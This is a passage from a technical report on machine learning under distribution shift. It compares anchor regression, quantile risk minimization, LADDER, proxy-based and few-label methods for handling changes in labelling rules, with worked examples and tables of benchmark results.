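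When the anchor is the domain, anchor regression uses only domain averages. Suppose one training domain has no shift, and the other has shifts that average zero but have a variance of 2. The average error is zero in both, so anchor regression gives 1.25 for every γ. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) introduces distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which also uses differences in variance. Kostin and colleagues' form of DRIG would give 1.125 here with γ = 3. If the variances differ, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does.

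Sometimes the data include only a noisy proxy for the anchor. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) show in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* that using a single proxy in place of the anchor gives less protection than intended. With a single anchor of variance 1, γ = 3 should protect against an average squared anchor value of up to 3. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, the method protects only up to 2. A larger γ could compensate, but the data don't show how noisy the proxy is.

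Two proxies with independent noise solve this problem. If W and Z each equal the anchor plus noise, the average of W × Z is the anchor's variance, because the noise terms average to zero. Oberst and colleagues use this product to recover the full guarantee. Both proxies must reflect every direction in which the anchor varies.

A similar compromise is possible without labels. In *Anchor PCA*, Seiter, Fries and colleagues (2026) adapt principal component analysis, which compresses data onto a few directions that keep most of the variation. Their method gives up some of that variation to favour directions that the domains share. In an example with three domains, they measured the reconstruction error before and after a perturbation.

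| Method | Error on original data | Error on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis | 93.3 | 243.3 |
| Partial preference for shared directions | 98.5 | 163.4 |
| Shared directions first | 113.8 | 172.5 |

The partial preference did better than the strict one in both cases. Seiter and colleagues prove that the strict preference is optimal in the limit of arbitrarily strong perturbations but call it too conservative for mild ones.

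### When the coefficient moves too

These models all keep β* fixed. The calculation below, which does not come from the papers, lets the label rule drift as well. Let the target's coefficient be β* + t, where t may lie anywhere between −r and r, and leave the noises unchanged. Write b₀ for the earlier best coefficient, β* + c/(S + M), and V for its worst-case risk. When the shift is as large as the bound allows, the risk of a predictor b is

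V + (S + M)(b − b₀ − t)²

The worst t is the end of the range that makes the squared term largest. If b differs from b₀, one of the two ends is more than r away, so b₀ is still the best choice. Its worst-case risk rises by (S + M)r².

| Bound M | Best coefficient | Worst-case risk, r = 0 | Worst-case risk, r = 0.2 | Invariant coefficient, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
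| 1 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.955 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.9375 | 1.0975 | 1.36 |

The same drift adds 0.08 to the loss when M = 1 and 0.16 when M = 3. Appearance shift therefore magnifies the effect of label-rule shift, because a wrong slope causes larger errors when the inputs are large. The earlier bound for classification, V + B × d, has no separate factor for this because d already averages the change in label probabilities over the target inputs.

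The drift raises worst-case risk more for the coefficient 1 than for b₀. With the coefficient 1, the risk rises from 1 to 1.28 when M = 1 and to 1.36 when M = 3. If β* rises to 1.2, a predictor that keeps the coefficient 1 accounts for neither the drift nor the correlation between the noises, and the two omissions add up. So, at least in this model, the possibility that the label rule changes is not a reason to use the invariant coefficient.

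The best predictor does change if the drift has a known direction. Suppose M = 1 and the coefficient can only rise, by anything from 0 to 0.4. This is the same as a guaranteed rise of 0.2 plus a drift of up to 0.2 either way, so the best coefficient becomes 1.45, with a worst-case risk of 0.955. Staying at 1.25 would give a worst-case risk of 1.195. The calculation also assumes that the correlation c between the noises stays the same. If c can change too, b₀ may no longer be best.

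Oberst and colleagues also use knowledge of direction, but for the anchor rather than the coefficient. In their targeted anchor regression, the user supplies the anchor's expected mean and covariance in the new setting, and the method protects against shifts within a region around that mean. In simulations, it did better than anchor regression when the expected shift occurred, but worse on the training distribution.

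### Directions that training never showed

The target's shift can differ from the training shifts in kind as well as in size, which is the only difference considered so far. For example, if a network is trained on photographs and paintings, sketches may differ from both in ways that photographs and paintings do not differ from each other.

Training data determine β* only along the directions in which the input shifts. In the example, the average of X × Y is Sβ* + c = 1.5 in an unshifted domain and (S + 1)β* + c = 2.5 in a domain with an average squared shift of 1, so the difference is β*. If the input never shifts in training, there is no difference to calculate, and β* = 1 with c = 0.5 fits the data as well as β* = −1 with c = 2.5.

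Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over all possible shifts and every model consistent with the training data. They call the result the worst-case robust risk. It is finite only if the user limits how large the coefficients can be.

Suppose we have only the unshifted domain and know that β* lies between −2 and 2. For a new shift with an average square of m, their formula becomes

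m(2 + |b|)² + (b − 1.5)² + 0.75

| New shift m | Best coefficient | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of 1.5 | Worst-case risk of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The best response to a large unseen shift is to ignore the input. Even then, m × 2² of the risk remains, which no method can remove and which grows in proportion to the size of the unseen shift. When shifts are in directions known from training, the best worst-case risk instead levels off, at 1 in our example.

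The floor depends on what the user knows. If we knew that β* was between 0.5 and 1.5, ignoring the input would no longer be best. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (Gu, Liao and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for data generated by hidden factors. If a new environment has no auxiliary labels (noisy stand-ins for the real label), the predictor with the best worst-case performance uses only the invariant factors. With such labels, it can also use other factors that have a stable effect on the real label.

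Kostin and colleagues tested their method on single-cell gene expression data. In some of the cells, the experimenters had suppressed one gene, which shifts the inputs in a particular direction. For each of 28 target genes, the task was to predict the gene's activity from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set contained 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments on the other two input genes.

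When the test cells had only the familiar kind of shift, anchor regression and DRIG gave the lowest errors. Once some of the shifts were unfamiliar, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The method that allows for unseen directions then did best, and its advantage grew as the share of unfamiliar shifts increased. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

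Anchor regression and DRIG both used γ = 50 throughout, which is very strong protection against the one shift seen in training. A smaller γ might have done less harm on unfamiliar shifts. The experiment is good evidence that strong protection against the wrong shift can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that every moderate γ would predict worse than least squares.

Leave-one-domain-out tests on PACS and OfficeHome probably resemble the harder condition, because the held-out style may differ from the training styles in ways that the training styles don't differ from one another. This would help explain why invariance methods often fail to beat ERM on these benchmarks, even if annotators apply the same labelling rule to every style.

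### A quantile of the domains instead of the worst one

The worst domain that the assumptions allow may also be very unlikely. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population, such as all the hospitals in a country. A predictor then has a distribution of risks across domains, and they minimize a chosen quantile α of it. With α = 0.9, they look for the predictor with the lowest risk bound that holds in 90% of domains, while α = 1 gives the worst-case objective again.

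In the linear model with one input, choosing a quantile amounts to choosing M. For every coefficient except β*, the risk increases with the size of the shift, so the 90% quantile of the risk occurs at the 90% quantile of the shift size. Suppose the average squared shift is 0 in half of all domains, 1 in 40% and 3 in 10%. The 90% quantile is then 1, which gives a coefficient of 1.25. Its risk is at most 0.875 in nine domains out of ten and 1 in the rest. Preparing for the worst domain instead lowers the risk in the most shifted domains from 1 to 0.9375 but raises it in unshifted domains from 0.81 to 0.89.

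Anchor regression has a similar interpretation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that with Gaussian data it minimizes a quantile of the mean squared error given the anchor. This error is a constant plus the square of a Gaussian variable, and 95% of such squares are below 3.84 times their average. So anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95% quantile, while ordinary least squares, which is the case γ = 1, minimizes about the 68% quantile.

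For other models, Eastwood and colleagues estimate the quantile from the risks in the training domains. They smooth these risks into a continuous curve whose upper tail extends beyond the largest of them, so the method can allow for a domain with a higher risk than any in training. As α approaches 1, the method forces the risks in all domains to be equal. If the model is linear and further conditions hold, the method then recovers the causal coefficients.

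The method was tested on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera site is a domain, with 243 sites for training and 48 for testing. GroupDRO, one of the methods compared, minimizes the highest risk among the training domains.

| Method | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Worst test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
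| Quantile method, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

GroupDRO did worse than ERM even on the worst test site, so preparing for the worst training domain did not help with new ones. The quantile method with α = 0.90 or 0.99 did better than ERM in all three columns. But α corresponded only loosely to the quantile it is meant to improve. Training with α = 0.90 gave the lowest 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and training with α = 0.25 was worse than ERM at every reported quantile.

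On a second data set, with 43,793 test domains of chemically similar molecules, the mean risk was almost the same for ERM (0.051) and for α = 0.99 (0.053), but the worst risk fell from 16.04 with ERM to 7.16 with α = 0.99. The domains averaged fewer than four molecules each, so a single odd molecule could determine the worst risk.

The method needs many domains. If domains are drawn independently and a predictor's risk varies continuously, a predictor tested on n domains has a 1/(n + 1) chance of doing worse on a new domain than on any of those n. This chance is 25% for three domains, as in PACS, and about 0.4% for 243. Eastwood and colleagues agree that benchmarks with four to six domains can't show whether a method controls the tail of the risk distribution. They report average accuracies of 86.5% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, each one percentage point above ERM.

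They also acknowledge that domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. To address this, they propose choosing 100 hospitals at random, training on their data, and then using the model across the country. This helps with our question because nobody has to specify which part of the process changes. If labelling conventions vary among the 100 hospitals, the risks reflect that variation along with any other, but they don't reflect a convention that changes everywhere after training.

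### Many small random shifts

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, question the idea of a fixed mechanism. When two teams repeat the same study, many small unintended differences may affect every part of the data, so an exactly invariant representation may not exist. They also consider protection against the worst case too conservative for many applications.

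In their model, a new distribution arises by cutting the old one into many small pieces and making each slightly more or less common at random. The average label in a group of similar inputs then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about

δ × √(variance of the label within the group / share of the group in the data)

where δ is the strength of the shift. Suppose δ = 0.02. If a group makes up 25% of the pictures and 90% of them have label A, that percentage typically moves by about 1 point. If a group makes up 1% of the pictures and half of them have label A, it moves by about 10 points. The relation between input and label is therefore least stable for rare and ambiguous inputs. A single limit r on the drift would be too loose for most pictures and too tight for some.

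Random shifts can cancel out, unlike worst-case ones. With four training domains whose shifts are independent and equally strong, averaging halves the typical error, from 10 points to 5 in the second group. If some domains resemble each other or the target, equal weights are no longer best. Jeong and Rothenhäusler use unlabelled inputs from the target to choose a weight for each training domain.

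They tested this by predicting income in Texas and Washington State from Californian data, to which they gradually added data from Puerto Rico. Their weighting kept the error low throughout. Equal weighting did worse, and so did a standard correction for covariate shift that weights each person separately.

The model also predicts that if two data sets deviate from the target in related ways, their deviations are related for every quantity one could measure. Jeong and Rothenhäusler looked for this pattern in gene activity from 44 human tissues. They compared how strongly 1,000 random pairs of genes vary together in one tissue and in another. For some pairs of tissues the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.708 in one comparison, but another had an R² of only 0.017. The model allows both results, because some pairs of tissues may be unrelated.

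That prediction is also the model's weak point for label-rule shifts, because the method uses it to estimate from the inputs alone how far the labels are likely to have moved. If annotators adopt a new convention while the pictures stay the same, the inputs show no sign of the change. A move from photographs to sketches is also hard to describe as many small random changes.

### Choosing a bound

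Worst-case methods suit problems where someone may deliberately look for the weakest point. Kostin and colleagues defend them for security and safety-critical uses, but accept that a "typical" new domain is a reasonable target if one can estimate how likely different domains are. Worst-case methods don't need a distribution over domains, though the user still has to supply a bound on the change. A quantile suits a user with dozens of comparable sites, and weighting suits one with a few similar data sets and some inputs from the new setting.

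In the linear example, it is safer to set M too high than too low. If we prepare for an average squared shift of 0 and the true value is 3, the risk is 0.56 above the lowest possible, compared with only 0.14 above if we prepare for 3 and the true value is 0. The higher M is therefore the better choice when both values seem equally likely. This holds for directions along which the training data identify the coefficient. In the gene-expression experiment, strong protection along one direction came with higher errors when the shift was in another.

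We can estimate M from inputs in the new setting instead of guessing it. The average square of these inputs is S + M, so if S = 1, an average square of 4 implies M = 3. For images, we would first need features in which such a distance is meaningful, and estimates of shift size on PACS and OfficeHome vary with the network that supplies the features.

Without such inputs, one can leave out each training domain in turn and keep the setting that best predicts the omitted domains. Oberst and colleagues did this with hourly air-pollution readings from five Chinese cities, using temperature as a proxy for season. For each city, they predicted each season after training on the other three, which made 20 cases. The procedure gave no extra protection in 11 cases and the maximum allowed in the other nine, so it did little to help find a moderate value.

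In those nine cases, the average squared error fell from 0.537 with least squares to 0.531 with protection. The targeted version, which used the temperature statistics of the season to be predicted, reached 0.525. These gains are small, but even in the worst of the nine cases, protection raised the error by only 0.006 and the targeted version by only 0.001.

Choosing a limit r on how far the label rule can drift requires labels from several domains. If only the inputs shift, the least-squares slope in a domain with an average squared shift of m should be β* + c/(S + m). In the example, the slopes for m = 0 and m = 1 are 1.5 and 1.25, which determine β* and c, and the slope for m = 3 should then be 1.125. If it is 1.3 instead, either the coefficient has drifted by about 0.18 or the noises have changed. Estimating β* and c uses two domains, so three training domains provide only one such check,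 which is a weak basis for limiting the drift in the next domain.

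## Can data from the new setting correct the label rule?

To use the methods in the last section, we must set a limit on the change before we know what it is. Data from the new setting might show us the change, and labels would do so directly. In the earlier example, annotators label a shape A with probability 0.9 in photographs and 0.4 in sketches. Ten labelled sketches of that shape are usually enough to tell which of these two probabilities applies. If we choose 0.9 when at least seven of the ten are labelled A, and 0.4 otherwise, we are wrong about 1% of the time when the true probability is 0.9 and about 5% when it is 0.4.

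Unlabelled sketches can't show which rule applies, however many there are, because the pictures are the same under both rules. So a method that uses only unlabelled inputs can correct the rule only under an assumption that links the rule to something visible in those inputs.

### Effects of the label

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use features that the label itself influences. They split the label probability in domain e into two parts:

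Pᵉ(y given x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

The function ρ is the same in every domain, so labelled training data are enough to estimate it. The function ψ may differ between domains but doesn't involve the label, so we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation.

Suppose hospitals use different criteria for a diagnosis but give every diagnosed patient the same treatment. In every hospital, a certain blood value then rises by 2 units on average in diagnosed patients (class 1) and by 0 in the others (class 2). Let p be the unknown probability of the diagnosis, in a new hospital, for patients with symptoms x. The average rise m among these patients mixes the two class averages, g₁ and g₂:

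m = p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂

Solving for p gives

p = (m − g₂)/(g₁ − g₂)

If the average rise in the new hospital is 1.2, then p = 1.2/2 = 0.6. This calculation requires no diagnoses from that hospital. ψ is the average m, and ρ is the formula that turns it into a probability. The method amounts to correcting for label shift separately for each set of symptoms.

Each added class adds an unknown probability, so L classes require L − 1 such effects. PACS would need six and OfficeHome would need 64. The class averages must also differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. When there are fewer effects, Goddard and Xiang assume that the class probabilities follow a logistic formula and choose the version of it that best fits the averages.

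The way the label produces each effect must stay fixed, but the mechanism that produces the label may change in any way. Hidden causes of the label are not a problem unless they also influence the effects. The conditioning features x must include the other causes of those effects and exclude anything the label influences.

This last condition means that the classifier uses only the average blood value among similar patients, not the patient's own, which can waste information. If the rise is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1, a patient whose value rose by 2 has the diagnosis with probability 0.92, not 0.6.

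If the effect is only roughly stable, we can calculate the resulting error. Suppose both class averages are 0.3 higher in the new hospital. An average of 1.2 then means a true probability of 0.45, so the estimate of 0.6 predicts the wrong class. In general, the error in p is the average drift divided by the gap between the classes, so here it is 0.3/2 = 0.15. With a gap of only 0.5, the same drift would shift the estimate by 0.6.

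Goddard and Xiang prove a finite-sample guarantee with the same dependence. With high probability, the target risk of their classifier exceeds that of the best choice of features by at most the sum of these terms:

- a constant times the largest difference between the training and target versions of the inverted table of class averages
- a penalty for differences among the training domains
- the errors in estimating the averages
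- a sampling term, part of which shrinks with the square root of the number of target inputs

Inverting the table involves dividing by the gap between the class averages, so the guarantee is weak when those averages are similar. The guarantee also uses the largest difference over all inputs, so a single rare input with an unstable effect can make it uninformative. The earlier bound, V + B × d, used an average instead. Nobody can compute the first term without target labels. Goddard and Xiang leave methods designed for approximate invariance to future work.

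In their two-class simulation, the method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilized regression, an invariance method. The coefficients linking causes to label were between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in the test, and the averages of the causes also changed sign. If the simulation follows the logistic formula in their worked example, these two sign changes largely cancel, so always answering class 1 would probably score well too.

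They also used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which an LED shines through two polarizing filters onto sensors. The task was to classify the light's green component into one of three levels. The experimenters kept that component in a low, medium or high range, depending on the domain. The neural-network version of the method did best for every choice of test domain, while ordinary classifiers reached at most about 50%. This is good evidence that the correction works on a physical system, but the intervention changed how common the labels were, and the comparison included no method for label shift. The competing methods also did not use the unlabelled test inputs.

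How the approach applies to pictures depends on whether the picture or the label came first. The method can't detect a new naming convention when an annotator names an existing picture, because nothing in the picture is an effect of the label. If an artist draws a horse on request, the whole drawing is an effect of the label, but moving from photographs to sketches changes how that effect looks.

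### Effects that change in a few ways

Ng and colleagues relax the requirement of fixed effects by allowing the distribution of the label's effects to vary, provided that a few parameters describe all the variation and that there are enough source domains to learn what those parameters do. Their method looks for parameter values that reproduce the unlabelled target inputs. If changes for different classes alter those inputs in distinguishable ways, only one label rule fits.

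Results on PACS suggest that unlabelled target pictures are valuable. Ng and colleagues report that a network trained only on the source styles averaged 76.6%, while DANN, which also used unlabelled target pictures, averaged 81.5%. Their own method beat the best earlier result of 92.3%. On sketches, DANN scored 9.9 points higher than the source-only network, but in DomainBed, where it had no target pictures, it scored lower than ERM on sketches.

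These gains don't show that any method corrected a label rule, since learning what sketches look like would raise accuracy even if the rule never changed. The theory doesn't cover PACS either. It requires more than 2n domains that vary in sufficiently different ways to recover n latent variables, so even two latent variables would need at least five domains, and PACS has four.

### Similar styles, similar rules

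LADDER, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, needs no effects of the label. It relies on the assumption that domains with similar styles have similar rules:

distance between the rules of e and e′ ≤ L × W₁(styles in e, styles in e′)

W₁ is the transport distance that Chen and Xia used to compare label distributions, applied here to style features. The constant L limits how fast the rule can change with style, so two domains with identical styles must have identical rules.

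LADDER first trains two sets of features, one for content and one for style, and freezes them. It then fits a separate classifier on the content features of each source domain. When unlabelled pictures from a new domain arrive, it measures the distance d_e between their styles and those of each source, keeps the K nearest sources, and gives each of them the weight

w_e = exp(−d_e/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

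The sum runs over the K sources, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest sources. The prediction is the weighted average of the classifiers' scores. With τ = 0.5 and two sources at distances 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Style therefore affects how much weight LADDER gives each source's rule, but it is not an input to the classifiers. The pooled predictors discussed earlier, whose error has a lower bound, do take style as an input.

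The weights depend only on differences between distances. Sources at distances 10.5 and 11 would also get 0.73 and 0.27, so you can't tell from the weights that the new style is far from both. At those distances, the smoothness condition allows the target's rule to differ from the nearest source's by up to 10.5 × L instead of 0.5 × L. An average of source rules also can't go beyond the range that the sources cover.

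Jiang and colleagues bound the expected error in the target classifier's coefficients, up to constants, by the sum of four terms:

- the error in fitting the source classifiers, which shrinks with the square root of the smallest source sample
- the error in estimating each domain's style distribution from a finite sample
- a coverage term, (K/E)^(1/m), for E source domains whose styles vary in m independent directions
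- the error in the learned features

With K = 1 and m = 2, halving the coverage term takes four times as many source domains. The style term shrinks even more slowly, as n^(−1/k) for sample size n and k style features. The experiments on real images used 128 style features, so increasing the sample from one image to 1,024 lowers the term by only about 5%. The bound shows what the method depends on, but it can't explain good results at this scale unless the styles vary in far fewer than 128 directions.

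All of this assumes that the smoothness condition holds exactly. If each domain's coefficients may differ by up to δ from what its style implies, the error in the coefficients grows by at most 2δ, by the triangle inequality. A small departure therefore adds little error, but a labelling convention unrelated to style can make δ large.

The experiments used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, and FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 land-use classes, where each year is a domain. The table shows averages over five training runs. Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications in each species, and weights rare and common species equally. ARM-CML also uses unlabelled target images, from which it computes an extra input for a single classifier.

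| Method | FMoW accuracy (%) | iWildCam accuracy (%) | iWildCam macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| Source classifiers with equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| Nearest source classifier only | 49.1 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On FMoW, equal weights give 3.0 of the 3.5 points that LADDER gains over ERM, so style distance contributes little. On iWildCam, style distance contributes 17 points, but LADDER's macro F1 is about the same as ERM's, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from common species. Different camera sites have different animals, and a classifier from a similar site has learned similar species frequencies. LADDER may be correcting label frequencies more than the rule that links an animal's appearance to its name.

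LADDER's accuracy on iWildCam also depended on grouping the test pictures by camera site. It used the known camera site of every test picture to compute separate weights for each site. With one set of weights for the whole test set, accuracy fell to 41.2%, slightly below ERM.

Jiang and colleagues checked the smoothness assumption indirectly on 55 pairs of FMoW years. They found a rank correlation of 0.53 between style distance and the loss of one year's classifier on the other year's images, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Style distance correlated more strongly (0.84) with how far the average content features of each class had moved. Classifiers may therefore transfer badly between distant years because the classes look different, even if the rule is the same.

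A simulation in which the labelling rule changes gives better evidence for the mechanism. The rule depended on a domain's position on a scale, with nine source domains between −5 and 5. At position 2, LADDER was 72.9% accurate, ERM 55.6% and the true rule 80.8%. At position 6, just outside the source range, LADDER was 86.2% accurate, ERM 41.9% and the true rule 91.8%. LADDER's coefficients were much further from the true ones at 6 than at 2, but they still mostly gave the right class. With a single unlabelled target example, LADDER did about as well as equal weighting. A style unlike any source would be a much harder test than position 6.

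### Proxies for the latent cause

A third assumption is that domains differ only in how common each value of the latent cause U is. A measurement that reflects U can then show how those frequencies have changed. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a measurement a proxy. In one of its examples, drones come from several manufacturers and U is manufacturing quality, which affects both a drone's design and its performance. The proxy is an expert's rough grade of that quality.

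We can illustrate this with the earlier example of two hidden causes, where the label for some input has probability 0.9 under u₁ and 0.2 under u₂. Suppose a yes-or-no proxy is positive 90% of the time under u₁ and 40% under u₂. The table shows what we would observe for that input in three domains.

| Domain | P(u₁ given x), unobserved | Share of positive proxies | Label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
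| Source 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Source 2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55, to be predicted |

Between the two sources, the label probability rises by 0.14 when the share of positive proxies rises by 0.10. The line through both points is

label probability = 1.4 × share of positive proxies − 0.36

At the target's share of 0.65, this gives the correct answer, 0.55. We didn't need to know U or how reliable the proxy is. The general method learns a "bridge function" of the input and the proxy. Averaging this function over the proxy values in a domain gives the expected label there.

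One source would not be enough to determine a line. Rahiminasab and colleagues generalize this point with a rank condition. They group all values of U that give the same distribution of proxy values, because the proxy can't distinguish them. The source domains must mix these groups in at least as many linearly independent ways as there are groups. Earlier methods required the proxy to distinguish every value of U.

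The distributions of X, Y and the proxy given U must all stay fixed. In this report's terms, the method corrects P(Y given X) after a change in the abduction map and assumes that the deduction map is stable. If the label probability under u₁ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the target, the proxies would not change and the prediction would still be 0.55, but the true figure would be 0.45. If instead the proxy became less reliable, and its share of positives fell by 0.05, the prediction would fall by 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07 even though the true figure had not changed. A proxy that barely distinguishes the causes gives a steeper line, which magnifies such errors.

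As with the huskies and wolves, a different mix of causes within one group can change the label probability, but here the proxy would not reveal the change. Rahiminasab and colleagues assume that the groups account for differences in the label among the source domains, but their theorem also requires this to hold in the target domain.

The practical algorithm chooses which examples to collect proxies for and also uses a few target labels. The table shows its mean squared error on simulated data and on Folktables, a set of US census records.

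| Method | Simulated, weakest shift | Simulated, strongest shift | Folktables, weakest shift | Folktables, strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with a few target labels | 0.073 | 0.728 | 0.038 | 0.158 |
| Earlier proxy method | 0.108 | 1.093 | 0.034 | 0.150 |
| New proxy method | 0.080 | 0.402 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| Reference with the full target pool | 0.047 | 0.197 | 0.031 | 0.128 |

The new method helps most when the shift is strong. But even for the census records, the researchers generated the hidden cause, the proxy and the label artificially, so the data satisfied the main assumptions by design. The earlier proxy method had no target labels for adjusting its bridge function, which may partly explain why it performed worse.

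### A few labelled examples

A handful of labelled target examples is rarely enough to train a new model from those examples alone. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how to combine them with plentiful source data in linear regression. They train several candidate models on the source data, each with a different subset of the features, and use the target labels to choose among them. Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidates.

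Their main example is loosely based on skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the target, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its mechanism. The table gives the expected squared error of three models trained on unlimited source data.

| Shift t | All four features | Causes and stable symptom | Causes only |
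|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The error with all features is 1/3 + t²/9, so the model with the stable symptom is better once t exceeds √1.5, or about 1.22. Using only the causes is never best. Without target data, we wouldn't know whether t exceeds 1.22.

The number of labels needed to choose a candidate depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best one. Kostin and colleagues prove that a number of labels proportional to log(number of candidates)/Δ is enough if there is enough source data and the best candidate is accurate. They also prove that with fewer than about 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error on the order of Δ, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled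 sample can require a number of labels proportional to 1/Δ².

For the shape at the start of this section, predicting 0.4 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.25 to the squared error, so 1/Δ is 4, and ten labels were enough. Predicting 0.85 instead adds only 0.0025, so 1/Δ is 400, and telling 0.9 from 0.85 with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 470 labels. Small changes in the rule therefore take many labels to detect, but missing them adds little error.

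The procedure behind the guarantee splits the labelled target examples in half. It trains a new model on one half and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If no candidate is left, it returns the new model. Otherwise it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, drops those far from the combination, and repeats. The procedure's error is at most a constant multiple of the error bound for training on the target alone.

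This protection doesn't require any invariance to hold. If the label's own equation changes so much that every candidate is bad, the first step should reject them all once there are enough labels. If the equation changes only slightly, a candidate can still be useful while there are few labels. Suppose the best candidate has an excess error of 0.01. A model trained on the target alone has an excess error of roughly the number of features divided by the number of labels, so with four features the candidate is better until there are about 400 labels, ignoring constants.

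The gain can be large when there are many features. For an excess error of 0.01 with 50 features, training on the target alone takes on the order of 5,000 labels. With an accurate candidate and wide margins, it takes on the order of 50 × log 50, or about 200. The theorem requires this minimum, so it doesn't cover a sample of five or ten labels.

In simulations of the skin cancer example, causal knowledge mattered most for medium shifts. With four labels, the procedure did worse than the stable model on these shifts, and the gap was generally larger when the list of candidates was longer. Eight labels reduced the gap. For large shifts, the procedure found the stable model even when the list contained every subset of the features, because the unstable candidates' errors grow with t² and are easy to spot. For small shifts, the procedure chose the model with all features whichever list it used.

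Kostin and colleagues also tried gene-expression data, with one gene as the label and nine as inputs. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the inputs, so they used all 512 subsets. They had no causal knowledge to narrow these down, so any improvement in that experiment comes from the labels and the selection procedure.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Data from the new domain | What must stay fixed | Effect of a small violation |
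|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-label separation | Inputs that include effects of the label | How the label produces those effects | Error equals the average drift divided by the gap between classes |
| LADDER | Inputs grouped by domain | The link between style and rule | Coefficients off by at most twice the departure |
| Proxies | Inputs and proxy values, plus a few labels in practice | How the latent cause produces input, label and proxy | Proxy errors grow with the slope, and changes in the deduction map go uncorrected |
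| Selection with target labels | Labelled examples | Nothing for the protection against harm, but a transferable relation for large gains | The best candidate's error rises until training on the target alone is better |

Labels seem the safest choice for a move from photographs to sketches. A new naming convention doesn't change the picture itself, three source styles are too few for LADDER to learn how rules vary with style, and a proxy can't be used to detect a change in the deduction map. The labelled sketches should be a random sample, because a convention that affects only some shapes won't show up in a sample without those shapes.

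The approaches can also be combined, because the selection step compares predictions however the candidates were produced. One candidate could be a LADDER classifier and another a model corrected through effects of the label. The proofs by Kostin and colleagues cover only linear models trained on subsets of the features, but labels from the new setting would still provide a test of the other assumptions there.

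## Does training on far more data remove the problem?

A model may need no data from a new setting if its training already covered something similar. Most of the networks compared so far were first trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images and few drawings. CLIP and its successors learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, including many drawings and paintings.

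CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors that we can compare. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with the vector of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose phrase is closest. This is called zero-shot classification if the model has had no labelled examples of the task.

### Accuracy on drawings and paintings

Models built on CLIP have nearly solved PACS. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) combines text prompts and image views with a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and uses no labels from the target style. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) train a linear classifier on a large CLIP network's frozen features, using three styles for training and the fourth for testing. In *SHED*, Gan and Wei (2026) fine-tune CLIP on the training styles after subtracting each style's average features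 from those of its pictures.

| Method | PACS (%) | OfficeHome (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot (Gan and Wei) | 96.2 | 82.0 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with ERM (Gan and Wei) | 96.1 | 83.3 | 59.9 |
| SHED | 97.6 | 87.7 | 63.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, combined prompts and views | 98.5 | 88.8 | – |
| Linear classifier on large CLIP | 98.6 | – | – |

For comparison, ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 85.5% on PACS and 66.5% on OfficeHome in the 2021 DomainBed tables.

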